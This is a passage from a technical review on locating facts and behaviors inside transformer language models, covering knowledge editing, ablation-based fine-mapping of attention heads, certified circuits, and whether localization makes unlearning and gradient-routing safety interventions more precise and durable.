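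Researchers could test this more directly by putting a fact in a known place. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained suitable models for another purpose. They taught Llama-3.1-8B invented facts using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In some versions, they added these matrices only to an early, middle or late quarter of the layers. Any fact such a model learned must depend on changes in that quarter, so researchers could try to overwrite the fact by editing other layers and see whether the edits worked.

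Their own results suggest that the best place also depends on how one makes the change:

| Layers that could change | Learned facts recalled | Correct on new uses of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Early quarter | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Late quarter | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| All layers | 89.6% | 82.0% |

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that late layers were the best of the three single regions for learning facts, whereas ROME and MEMIT usually edit early or middle layers. Late layers did better than early ones on new uses of the facts in all five models tested. However, adding a fact through training may differ from replacing an existing one, and Ramnauth and Scassellati warn that their results do not show that facts belong to separate modules.

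### Do more precise locations help?

The best evidence that localization can improve editing comes from a method that selects individual neurons. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, argue that tracing finds places that respond to the subject but gives too little weight to which fact about the subject is being requested. This fits the limitation of ROME's key. When they used ROME to change one fact about a subject in LLaMA-2, other facts about that subject stayed the same only about half the time. In one example, after they changed the occupation of the American actress Jean Smart to cello teacher, the edited model gave her birthplace as a town in the Czech Republic.

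Their method, FiNE, gives each neuron a score for each token of the old answer:

score = the neuron's activation × the amount that one unit of activation adds directly to the token's logit

It selects the highest-scoring neurons outside the last few layers, typically about 20 per fact, and trains a change to their output weights. This changes around 100,000 numbers in LLaMA-2, compared with 45 million for ROME.

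Pan and colleagues also ran each method without its localization step, and for FiNE this meant choosing neurons at random. The results for LLaMA-2 were:

| Method | New answer given | New answer given when the prompt uses another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| ROME without localization | 96.8% | 70.2% | 62.9% |
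| FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| FiNE with random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |

FiNE was much better than ROME at leaving other facts alone, but editing random neurons did so nearly as well. Most of the improvement must therefore come from how FiNE makes the change, perhaps because it alters so few weights. Choosing the right neurons mattered more when the prompt used another name for the subject, raising the success rate from 73.9% to 89.8%. In GPT-J, it also raised the basic success rate from 85.6% to 99.8%. Localization did help, but less than a comparison between FiNE and ROME alone would suggest.

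Without localization, ROME's success rate fell by only about 2 points. It also left more of the other facts unchanged, but the edited model's text became more repetitive.

FiNE's benefits don't show that the selected neurons store the fact. The score is higher for neurons that push the model toward the words of the old answer. When Pan and colleagues edited the citizenship of the Indian actress Pooja Hegde, the top neurons in GPT-J were ones that promote words like "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "Gujarat". Such neurons may help the model produce "India" for many people. These neurons were also mostly in higher layers than the ones ROME edits. When the researchers restricted FiNE to a single layer of LLaMA-2, its success rate was at least 99% at each of the five layers they tried, from layer 5 to layer 25.

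According to the older and stronger theory of knowledge neurons, a few neurons express a particular fact, and changing them will change it. To find these neurons, researchers gradually raise each neuron's activation from zero and add up its effect on the right answer. In tests by Pan and colleagues, GPT-J gave the intended answer less often after edits based on this method (18.1% of the time) than before them (21.5%).

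Critics of the theory have also applied its method to grammar. They found a neuron that seemed to represent the plural, because it was active for "these" and "those" but not for "this" and "that". Switching it off made plural words less likely, but changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most about 5% of cases. Switching it off also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. The neuron may therefore reflect which words tend to occur together more than a rule of grammar, and the same could be true of neurons that seem to hold facts.

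The critics also questioned what counts as a successful edit. They used ROME to change the capitals of countries, and the edited models gave the new answer to the original question at least 96% of the time. When they reversed the question, the answer was consistent with the edit only about a quarter of the time in GPT-2 XL and a third of the time in LLaMA-2. An edit can therefore have a nearly perfect rewrite score even if the model still gives the old fact when the question is reversed.

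## Could researchers report a credible set of components instead of one?

Geneticists who can't tell which of several variants is causal report a credible set. Researchers could do the same with heads or layers that they can't tell apart. Nobody appears to have applied a genetic fine-mapping method directly to a language model's components, although several existing tools do part of what this would require. The method would need changes first, because components can be hard to tell apart when each may be able to produce the behavior alone, and fine-mapping usually doesn't account for this.

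### Where the two problems match

| Genetics | Language models |
|---|---|
| A variant | A component |
| Variants that correlate because people inherit them together | Components whose activations correlate, often because they read nearly the same residual stream |
| An association study | Probing |
| A laboratory assay that changes one variant | Patching |
| An interaction between genes | An interaction effect between components |

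Neighboring layers are the closest match to neighboring variants. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream looks much the same before and after it. Researchers often measure this similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that it was often close to 1 between neighboring layers in Llama and Qwen models. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found that it stayed above 0.95 over stretches such as layers 23 to 28 of one model.

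These figures make the layers look harder to separate than they are. A transformer's activations tend to share a common direction whatever the text is, which raises the similarity between any two of them. Two layers could have a similarity of 0.95 and still differ in the small part that distinguishes Seattle from Paris. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) removed some of this shared part by subtracting each layer's average activation. Neighboring layers were still fairly similar, and more so in larger models. Fine-mapping depends on how much two layers' activations vary together across prompts.

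A multi-layer tracing window resembles a block of genetic variants that people inherit together. In GPT-2 XL, ten of the 48 windows contain layer 20, and nine of those ten also contain layer 21. Across the 48 windows, the correlation between containing layer 20 and containing layer 21 is 0.87. This makes the two layers hard to separate by tracing, just as neighboring variants are hard to separate in an association study. Ancestry determines the blocks in DNA, but researchers choose the windows, so they could instead restore random subsets of layers, in which layers 20 and 21 would appear together only by chance.

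### Where they differ

Correlation alone can't make a component that doesn't affect the output look causal in a patching experiment. If head B's activation merely correlates with head A's, replacing B's activation leaves A's unchanged, and the model gives the same answer.

Methods that only observe activations lack this protection. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes were by far the best method for recovering known concepts, but their performance dropped sharply once two concepts were correlated at about 0.9 in the data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used regression on activations to find circuits in GPT-2 small. One of its examples is a spurious correlation between an activation pattern representing "-self" and an earlier one representing hunger and thirst.

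More importantly, better evidence affects the probabilities differently in the two fields. If {A, B} is a genetic credible set for a single effect, a better experiment should raise one variant's probability and lower the other's. If A and B are heads that can each do a job, the probability that each one matters should approach 1, and no experiment will reduce the pair to a single head. A bare list of {A, B} wouldn't distinguish these cases.

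The regression model behind most fine-mapping also assumes that effects add up, so it leaves out interactions between genes. In a language model, leaving out interactions between components can hide the redundancy that makes a behavior's location ambiguous.

### Two heads with a correlation of 0.98

Suppose the activations of heads A and B have a correlation of 0.98, but only A affects the answer. A researcher who runs the equivalent of an association study might get a z-score of 6.0 for A and 5.88 for B. The formula from the genetic example gives a probability of 0.66 for A and 0.34 for B, so the 95% credible set is {A, B}.

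More data would help here, and adding prompts is much easier than recruiting people. With ten times as many prompts, A's probability would rise to about 99.8%. But this works only if the regression includes everything relevant. If the researcher leaves out a third head that drives both the answer and A's activation, more prompts will make A look increasingly certain even if A has no effect on the answer.

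Random ablation avoids this problem. On each run, the researcher tosses one coin to decide whether to ablate A and another to decide whether to ablate B. The coin tosses are independent, so whether A is on has no correlation with whether B is on, however similar their activations are. The table shows the score in each condition for four possible models:

| | Only A matters | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
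|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ablated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ablated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B ablated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average effect of A** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average effect of B** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A head's average effect is the mean score when it is on minus the mean score when it is off. The interaction is calculated as in the earlier example of two switches.

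If only A matters, the experiment identifies A, and the credible set shrinks to {A}. In the other three models, both heads have an average effect of 0.5, so an additive regression can't distinguish between these models, but the interaction between the heads can. Neither analysis favors one head over the other, which is correct because A and B have identical roles in all three models.

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which explanations they can't distinguish with their measurements, a group known as an equivalence class. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The last three models belong to one equivalence class if researchers look only at average effects, but measuring the interaction separates them.

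Ablating both heads can also reveal that a candidate is missing. If the score stays at 1, some other component must be able to produce the behavior. A and B would then each have an average effect of zero, even if they alone normally produce it.

The direction of patching matters too when one component feeds another. In *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026), which studies where a fine-tuned model's new abilities come from, one example is a chain in which a first component affects the output only through a second. Each component accounts for the whole effect when a researcher measures it separately, so adding the two measurements counts the effect twice. Noising and denoising also give different pictures of such a chain:

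| Relation between A and B | Copying corrupted activations into a clean run | Copying clean activations into a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Only corrupting both breaks the answer | Restoring either one restores the answer |
| Both are needed, side by side | Corrupting either one breaks the answer | Only restoring both restores the answer |
| A works only through B | Corrupting either one breaks the answer | Restoring either one restores the answer |

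A researcher could mistake a chain for two redundant heads when using denoising alone, or for two heads that contribute side by side when using noising alone. Running the randomized experiment in both directions distinguishes all three cases, at least in this idealized form.

### Random ablations in real models

The existing method closest to fine-mapping comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They ablated random sets of heads and fitted the regression

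accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the ablated heads + error

using the lasso. They assume that only a few heads matter much for a task and that the effects of these heads roughly add up. Any interaction becomes part of the error.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they ran 100 random ablations on a sample of 100 math word problems. Ablating the top five heads then lowered accuracy on the full test by an average of 41 percentage points, but the average on four general tests by only 1 point. A slower search, which tests every head before each choice, needs 5,120 evaluations instead of 100.

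The method finds heads that matter, but it is less reliable at identifying the exact top five. Bair and colleagues compared its choices with a ranking from ablating each head separately. With 100 random ablations, it found on average only a third of the top five heads in that ranking, and with 300 it found just over half. They explain that two heads account for most of the effect. Ablating only L16H21 and L15H13 lowered accuracy by 35 points, and earlier research had found that these heads tend to attend to the first and second numbers in a sum. The other three have smaller effects, which makes them hard for the method to rank. Unlike a list of five heads, a credible set would show that the first two are more certain than the other three.

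*ProxySPEX* (2025) does model interactions between heads. It fits a series of decision trees to the results of random ablations, so the estimated effect of one head can depend on which others are ablated. The experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about US history, using three blocks of three layers each, near the start, middle and end of the model. When most heads in a block were removed, keeping the heads selected by this method gave higher accuracy than keeping those selected by the lasso. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in the later layers.

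Bair and colleagues consider interactions unnecessary for their purpose. Using 300 ablations across the whole model, their method found five heads whose removal lowered math accuracy by 41.1 points. Removing the heads found by ProxySPEX lowered it by 41.9 points, but ProxySPEX used 500 ablations and searched only 96 heads. However, the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 ablations for each block. The comparison also scores methods by how much damage removing the heads causes, which gives little evidence of whether the methods find backups.

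Researchers can also score whole sets of heads instead of adding up individual effects. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) did this with simple symbolic yes/no prompts, then tested the chosen heads on a task in ordinary language. Ablating eight of them lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. This shows that the set matters as a whole, but not that every head in it matters or that no other set would work.

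### What a full procedure might look like

The following procedure combines these ideas with fine-mapping. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the behavior, the prompts and the score, and decide how large an effect has to be to count. In a trained network, few effects are exactly zero, so the threshold might be 5% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores.
2. List the candidates at several levels of detail, such as single heads, small groups of heads, whole layers and short runs of layers. Give each a prior probability. The priors could be equal, or could come from attribution patching on a separate set of prompts.
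3. Patch random combinations of candidates, in both directions.
4. Fit a model that includes interactions:

   score = baseline + sum of single effects + sum of pair effects + error

Most effects should have a high prior probability of being negligible. Researchers can then turn the posterior probabilities into the smallest sets that the data support, and report any strong interactions next to them. To check the procedure, they can run it on models whose mechanisms are known and see whether 95% sets contain a real component about 95% of the time.

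Step 3 requires a compromise on how many heads to ablate in each run. If each run ablates 5% of the heads, two particular heads are off together in only one run out of 400, which is too few to measure most interactions. Ablating half of the heads would turn off each pair together in a quarter of the runs, but the model would probably no longer work. Some heads also have to be left out of the random selection because ablating even one of them does too much damage. Bair and colleagues found that removing one such head, L1H29 in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered math scores by 81 points and general scores by 38.

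A researcher could screen all the heads first and then study a shortlist. Ten candidates have only 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all, as Yavuz did with groups of 12 neurons. However, the screening may discard a backup head before the researcher can detect it. Screening again with the strongest candidates ablated would reduce this risk.

In many recent models, several heads use the same key and value weights and differ only in their queries, which suggests useful groups for step 2. Bair and colleagues sometimes found several important heads in one such group. If the data can't separate those heads, reporting the whole group is more natural than choosing one head arbitrarily.

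For step 5, a suitable tool already exists in statistics. Spector and Janson (2022), in *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, introduced BLiP, which converts the output of any Bayesian analysis into separate groups that each probably contain a real effect. It prefers small groups. By default, it chooses groups that don't overlap so as to maximize

sum over the chosen groups of (probability that the group contains an effect ÷ number of members),

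subject to a limit on false discoveries. In a strict version, every group must have at least a 95% probability of containing an effect.

Suppose head A has a 0.97 probability of having an effect. Heads B and C have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.46, and at most one of them has an effect, so the pair has a probability of 0.96. Reporting {A} and {B, C} gives 0.97 + 0.96/2 = 1.45, while merging all three heads into one group would give at most 1/3. Reporting {A} and {B} would give slightly more, 1.47, but B alone is far below the 95% limit. BLiP therefore reports A individually and groups B with C, because the data don't clearly distinguish them.

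SuSiE also produces sets of this kind, but it assumes additive effects, while BLiP can use probabilities from a model with interactions. Spector and Janson also applied BLiP to existing analyses of two datasets. One was UK Biobank data, where over 40% of the variants had a correlation of at least 0.99 with a nearby variant. The other was a survey of the night sky, where the task was to locate stars in blurred images. BLiP increased the number of discoveries, weighted by their precision, by 30% to 120%. Its limit on false discoveries is reliable only if the probabilities it receives are correct.

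BLiP would need some help with redundant heads. Suppose either D or E is enough, and the experiments have shown this clearly. Both heads then have a probability close to 1 of mattering, so BLiP would report {D} and {E} as two separate discoveries, exactly as it would if their effects added up. The report has to include the interaction as well:

| Result | Meaning | What more data would do |
|---|---|---|
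| {A}, 97% | A very probably has an effect | Confirm or reject A |
| {B, C}, 96% | One of them very probably has an effect, but it is unclear which | Possibly separate B from C |
| {D} and {E}, with a strong negative interaction | Either one is enough | Confirm that both matter |

### Testing the probabilities

Step 6 is the hardest to do well. A network with a mechanism in a known place is the equivalent of a geneticist's simulated trait. Asiaee planted mechanisms in small artificial transformers and in simpler causal systems, and activation patching recovered most of the planted components, even with decoys present. The decoys had large activations but little influence on the output, so ranking components by activation size gave misleading results.

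Recovering most of the right components doesn't show that a procedure's probabilities are accurate. To check the probabilities, a researcher would have to run the procedure on many planted mechanisms. If the true success rate were 95%, the observed rate across 100 credible sets would usually fall between 91% and 99% by chance, so a test of about this size could detect only serious overconfidence.

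Most of the Tracr models described earlier would be too easy a test because they have no interactions. The planted mechanisms need to include backups, chains and many components with tiny effects. Even then, a trained language model might differ from the test models in a way nobody thought to simulate, as happened to SuSiE with traits that depend on thousands of small genetic effects.

### What existing guarantees cover

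Several methods already attach statistical guarantees to localization, but each covers only one source of error.

To calculate their limit on the effects that attribution patching misses, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and estimate each one's effect as

average change when the subset includes the component − average change when it doesn't.

In one experiment, the limit covered every component outside the top 1,024. This limit relies on effects roughly adding up, and it applies to each component separately. Suppose two low-ranked components can each produce the behavior, and each component has a 1% chance of being included in any subset. When a subset includes the first, it also includes the second only 1% of the time, so the first has an estimated effect of 0.01 on a scale where breaking the behavior counts as 1. The researcher would be right to conclude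 that no single component with a large effect is missing, but would still miss a pair that controls the whole behavior.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses a different error, drawing a conclusion from too few prompts. Researchers often check their results as an experiment runs and stop when the evidence looks strong enough, which makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone looks. With 2,000 measurements, the simplest version extends 7 percentage points on either side of the estimate, compared with 3 points for a similar interval with a sample size fixed in advance. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary extends about half a point.

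Asiaee used this method to test five circuits for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads. Each test replaced the circuit's corrupted activations with clean ones. All five circuits restored 96% to 97% of the behavior on average, and fewer than 120 measurements were enough to establish that each restored at least 90%. The tests give strong evidence about each circuit but don't help to choose between them. The three-head circuit's success is not very surprising, because its heads are name movers, whose clean activations already include the effects of earlier heads. Asiaee says explicitly that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem.

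The guarantee also depends on the score and on the interventions. Asiaee's patching score counts recovery below 0 as 0 and recovery above 1 as 1. If a patch's recovery is 0.2 on half of the prompts and -0.2 on the rest, its true average effect is zero, but its average score is 0.1. In another experiment, a simplified version of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits agreed with the original 98% of the time when the test swapped each of its internal values with a probability of 0.1, but only 56% of the time when the probability was 0.5.

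Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to the set of prompts won't change a circuit. They delete each prompt at random with a fixed probability, search for a circuit using the prompts that remain, and repeat this many times. A component that appears in nearly all the circuits is in, and one that appears in hardly any is out. For the rest, the method gives no verdict. The number of changes that a verdict can survive is

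log(1.5 − threshold) ÷ log(deletion probability), rounded down.

If the threshold and the deletion probability are both 0.9, this gives 4. A random deletion removes any four particular prompts 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and changes to those prompts then make no difference. Changing four prompts can therefore lower a component's share of the circuits from 90% to about 56% at worst, which is still a majority. In tests on GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But if a search method makes the same mistake on every sample, that mistake would receive a perfect certificate.

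Parekh varies the cutoffs instead of the prompts and records how often each edge survives. He calls these frequencies analogous to posterior inclusion probabilities, though without their formal guarantees. The analogy is loose because an edge that survives every cutoff may still have little effect. In one analysis, the rank correlation between an edge's frequency and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

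Neither kind of frequency handles ties well. Suppose a circuit needs either head A or head B, and the search keeps whichever scores higher on a given run. Each head will appear in about half of the circuits. Anani and colleagues' method wouldn't classify either head as in or out of the circuit, and Parekh's strictest circuit, which keeps only what survives every setting, would contain neither, although the model can't do the task without at least one of them. Parekh lists edges that survive at least half of the settings as possible alternatives, but a frequency for each edge doesn't show which edges replace each other. Researchers could use the same runs to count how often A appears when B is missing. If it almost always does, the two belong in the same set.

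## What does this mean for safety interventions aimed at specific components?

Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, point out that this matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. Most methods use a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. They then adjust the weights to minimize

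loss = *a* × unlearning loss on the forget set + *b* × ordinary loss on the retain set.

A targeted version of a safety intervention changes only selected weights and freezes the rest, an approach Zhang and colleagues call targeted optimization. Developers hope this will preserve skills that depend on other weights. They also hope that removing knowledge where the model stores it will be harder to reverse than blocking its path to the output.

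When a behavior's location is ambiguous, editing one component may fail to remove the behavior and may damage other skills. Suppose two MLP layers each add 3 points to the score of a dangerous answer, and a researcher who has found only the first layer trains it to subtract 4 points instead. The total falls from 6 to −1 and the model answers differently, but the second layer still stores the knowledge. Further training that returns the first layer's contribution to zero would raise the total to 3 and bring the dangerous answer back. The first layer may also support harmless skills, which the edit would damage. Later training on other tasks may also make the behavior depend on different components.

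### Unlearning with the location known

When a targeted edit fails, either the researcher chose the wrong location or the right one doesn't help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated these possibilities by choosing the location themselves. They worked with value vectors, the weights that set what each neuron adds to the residual stream, and used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors:

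1. They trained a model on 90% of the questions, allowing all its weights to change.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the remaining questions by changing only those vectors.
3. They made the model unlearn those remaining questions, either by changing the same vectors or by changing a different random 10%.

A model usually loses some of what it should keep during unlearning, so the researchers plotted forgetting against retention throughout the process and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. The table shows the average area over five runs for each of four unlearning methods.

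| Method | Llama 3.1, true location | Llama 3.1, random location | OLMo 2, true location | OLMo 2, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true location did better in four of these eight comparisons, and in five of eight by a second measure. All 16 p-values were above 0.3. Five runs might be too few to detect a small advantage, but the averages in the table never differ by more than 0.007. In a separate test, vectors chosen by three published localization methods did slightly worse than random ones in both models.

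In the random condition, the vectors that had learned the facts did not change. The model's outputs still looked as if it had forgotten them, presumably because a tenth of the value vectors, spread over the whole model, is enough to cancel a signal from elsewhere. These results show that the two locations are equally good for suppressing facts, but not whether the facts would return equally easily.

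In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with larger sets of training data. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on these people's personal details. Training on a group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the weights in most of the model, while training on ordinary text could change any weight. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not reliably memorize the details.

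The researchers then had the models unlearn three of the groups. They scored localization by the probability that a random weight from the right set showed more sign of targeted change than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model, and SimNPO can change all the weights. OracleGrad can change only the right ones. The results for email addresses in the smaller model were:

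| Method | Localization score | Tokens still correct in addresses to forget | Tokens still correct in addresses to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

AlphaEdit and MemFlex could hardly have scored well on localization, because they select whole parts of the model and the researchers had scattered the details at random through nearly all of those parts. Methods with low localization scores could still suppress the details well. For phone numbers, MemFlex and SimNPO left only 1.5% and 1.7% of the tokens correct, compared with 6.3% for OracleGrad.

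Knowing the location seemed to matter more for side effects and durability. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5 points. To test durability, the researchers trained each unlearned model on other people's details and then asked it repeatedly about 100 people it should have forgotten. Models unlearned with OracleGrad revealed the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did just as well for phone and driver's license numbers.

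OracleGrad also uses a different unlearning loss from the other methods, so its advantage may not come entirely from the location. A fairer comparison would apply the same loss to an equally large random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did. Here that would be 15%, because the three groups used 5% each. Researchers could then repeat the durability test.

### Removing Perl from a model

Real capabilities have no known location, and they share weights with skills that a developer wants to keep. Proud and Fram, at the AI company Reflection, studied this problem using harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, including the programming language Perl. They tested whether edited versions of Qwen3-8B could still write working Perl programs. They accepted an edit only if the success rates for Python and Bash each fell by less than 10 points and the model still predicted general text almost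 as well.

The experiments mainly used RMU, which pushes the model's activations on forget-set text toward a random direction while keeping its activations on other text near their original values. All five runs that edited only layer 6 reached the target for Perl at some point without breaking the limits. When runs edited more layers, at most two out of five did. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, leaving almost no chance to stop at the right moment.

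But the edits to layer 6 were easy to reverse. Training on only eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance in all five models, so the narrow edit achieved only the first of the two hoped-for benefits. The number of layers edited may not be the only reason, because the wider edits also differed in which layers they changed and how strongly.

Proud and Fram also tested four methods that try to locate a concept before removing it. None clearly beat an untargeted edit, but the reasons differed:

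- A method that splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into simpler pieces failed on all 34 facts, even though the researchers had tuned it on those same facts. Weak edits left the facts intact, and strong ones damaged neighboring facts or general text. The method sometimes selected identical pieces for different facts.
- A related method for facts about film directors was more specific than removing random pieces. It lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before harming other film facts. Untargeted RMU lowered it by about 70 points, but the researchers did not check the side effects at that depth.
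- A method that edits interpretable features made knowledge of Harry Potter and Ireland harder to recover than RMU did. Several edits to random features also resisted recovery, so the type of edit may matter more than the features.
- Resetting the input vectors for certain names in a small model lowered recall of related facts to 6%. Vectors from a similar model restored it to about 80%, but those vectors may have brought facts with them, so the test did not establish where the original facts were.

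The first case is good evidence against that method on that model. In the second, localization made the intervention somewhat specific, but the intervention removed too little of its target. The third and fourth cases leave it unclear whether localization helps.

### Locations that move during training

A correct location can also go out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly searched for circuits while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured movement with

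circuit distance = sum over all edges of |effect before training − effect after training|,

scaled to make tasks comparable. Attention components consistently moved more than MLP components. Even on a task that the model already did well, choosing the right gendered pronoun, training replaced many of the important components.

A further experiment tested whether a circuit found before training was a good guide to which weights to train. On arithmetic, updating 800 components from the original circuit worked better than updating the whole model. Updating 800 random components worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from changing fewer weights. A circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning was a better guide, but finding it requires a trial training run first.

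They also compared unlearning on two tasks. The first, WMDP-Bio, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, which they expected to depend mainly on MLP blocks. The second, induction, involves continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text and depends mainly on attention. The last column shows accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that the model was supposed to keep answering after unlearning.

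| Unlearned task | Weights updated | Accuracy on the unlearned task | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| WMDP-Bio | Random components | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| WMDP-Bio | Located components | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random components | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Located components | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Localization helped slightly more with biology, where it added 2.0 points of forgetting, than with induction, where it added 0.3. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the slower movement of MLP circuits, and argue that localization looks useful in many unlearning studies because those studies test factual knowledge. However, induction accuracy was already below 5% with random components, so no method could have improved on them by much. MLP circuits also moved in the biology unlearning run that updated all the weights,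 with a circuit distance of 0.57, compared with 0.84 for attention.

### Editing where the model looks up a fact

The best evidence for targeted unlearning comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing and attribution patching tend to select components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Editing those components may block one way of answering while the fact remains in the residual stream. Instead, they targeted the MLP layers that first add the fact to the stream.

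To find these layers for facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes to identify the sport after each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so they used path patching instead. They first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP blocks that most influence the answer through those components.

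The experiments fine-tuned only selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to change which sport the models associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. The comparisons included selecting parts by causal tracing or attribution patching, selecting random components or random MLP layers, and fine-tuning the whole model. In most cases, the selected parts had the same number of parameters.

The edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, where they produced the new answer over 40% more often than edits based on the other methods. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still read the original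 sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, while the lookup edits had removed much more of it, which is a plausible explanation for the difference.

The retraining result comes from one task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, retraining the model on half the players naturally generalized to the rest, so the test could not compare the methods. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned much, wherever the edit was made. Most methods also performed about equally well when the edit covered a whole sport.

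These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose true and random locations both included value vectors from across the whole model, in early layers as well as late ones. Editing the right stage of a computation may matter more than finding the exact weights that store a fact. This would also explain why Guo and colleagues found large differences between methods that selected different stages.

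*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu et al., 2025) provides further evidence that location can matter. It identifies individual parameter vectors associated with hundreds of concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the concepts while the model was running. Ablating the vectors themselves removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

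### Choosing the location before training

Developers can avoid much of the ambiguity by deciding where a capability will go before the model learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this by controlling which data can update which weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking and used it to confine biology to a small part of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. They then treated three kinds of text differently:

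1. Text labeled as biology could update only the reserved weights.
2. For some of the other text, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
3. The remaining text could update everything.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The third step is necessary because labels are imperfect. A classifier may miss the biology in an article about medicine, so some biology can reach the rest of the model. The researchers expected the reserved weights to absorb most of it, because those weights already handle biology and so receive the strongest updates from such text.

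They tested this on a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, about 144 million tokens, removing the reserved weights left the model as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.965 ÷ 144, or about 0.7%. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

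The Wikipedia model also resisted relearning. The table shows how much further training each model needed to predict biology text as well as a model with nothing removed.

| How the researchers removed biology | Training steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

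By this measure, masking was about as durable as never showing the model the articles, and seven times as durable as RMU. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the stricter filter did. Masking required about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Some of the resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall, because a comparison that adjusted for this found that its recovery eventually matched that of a model trained without biology articles.

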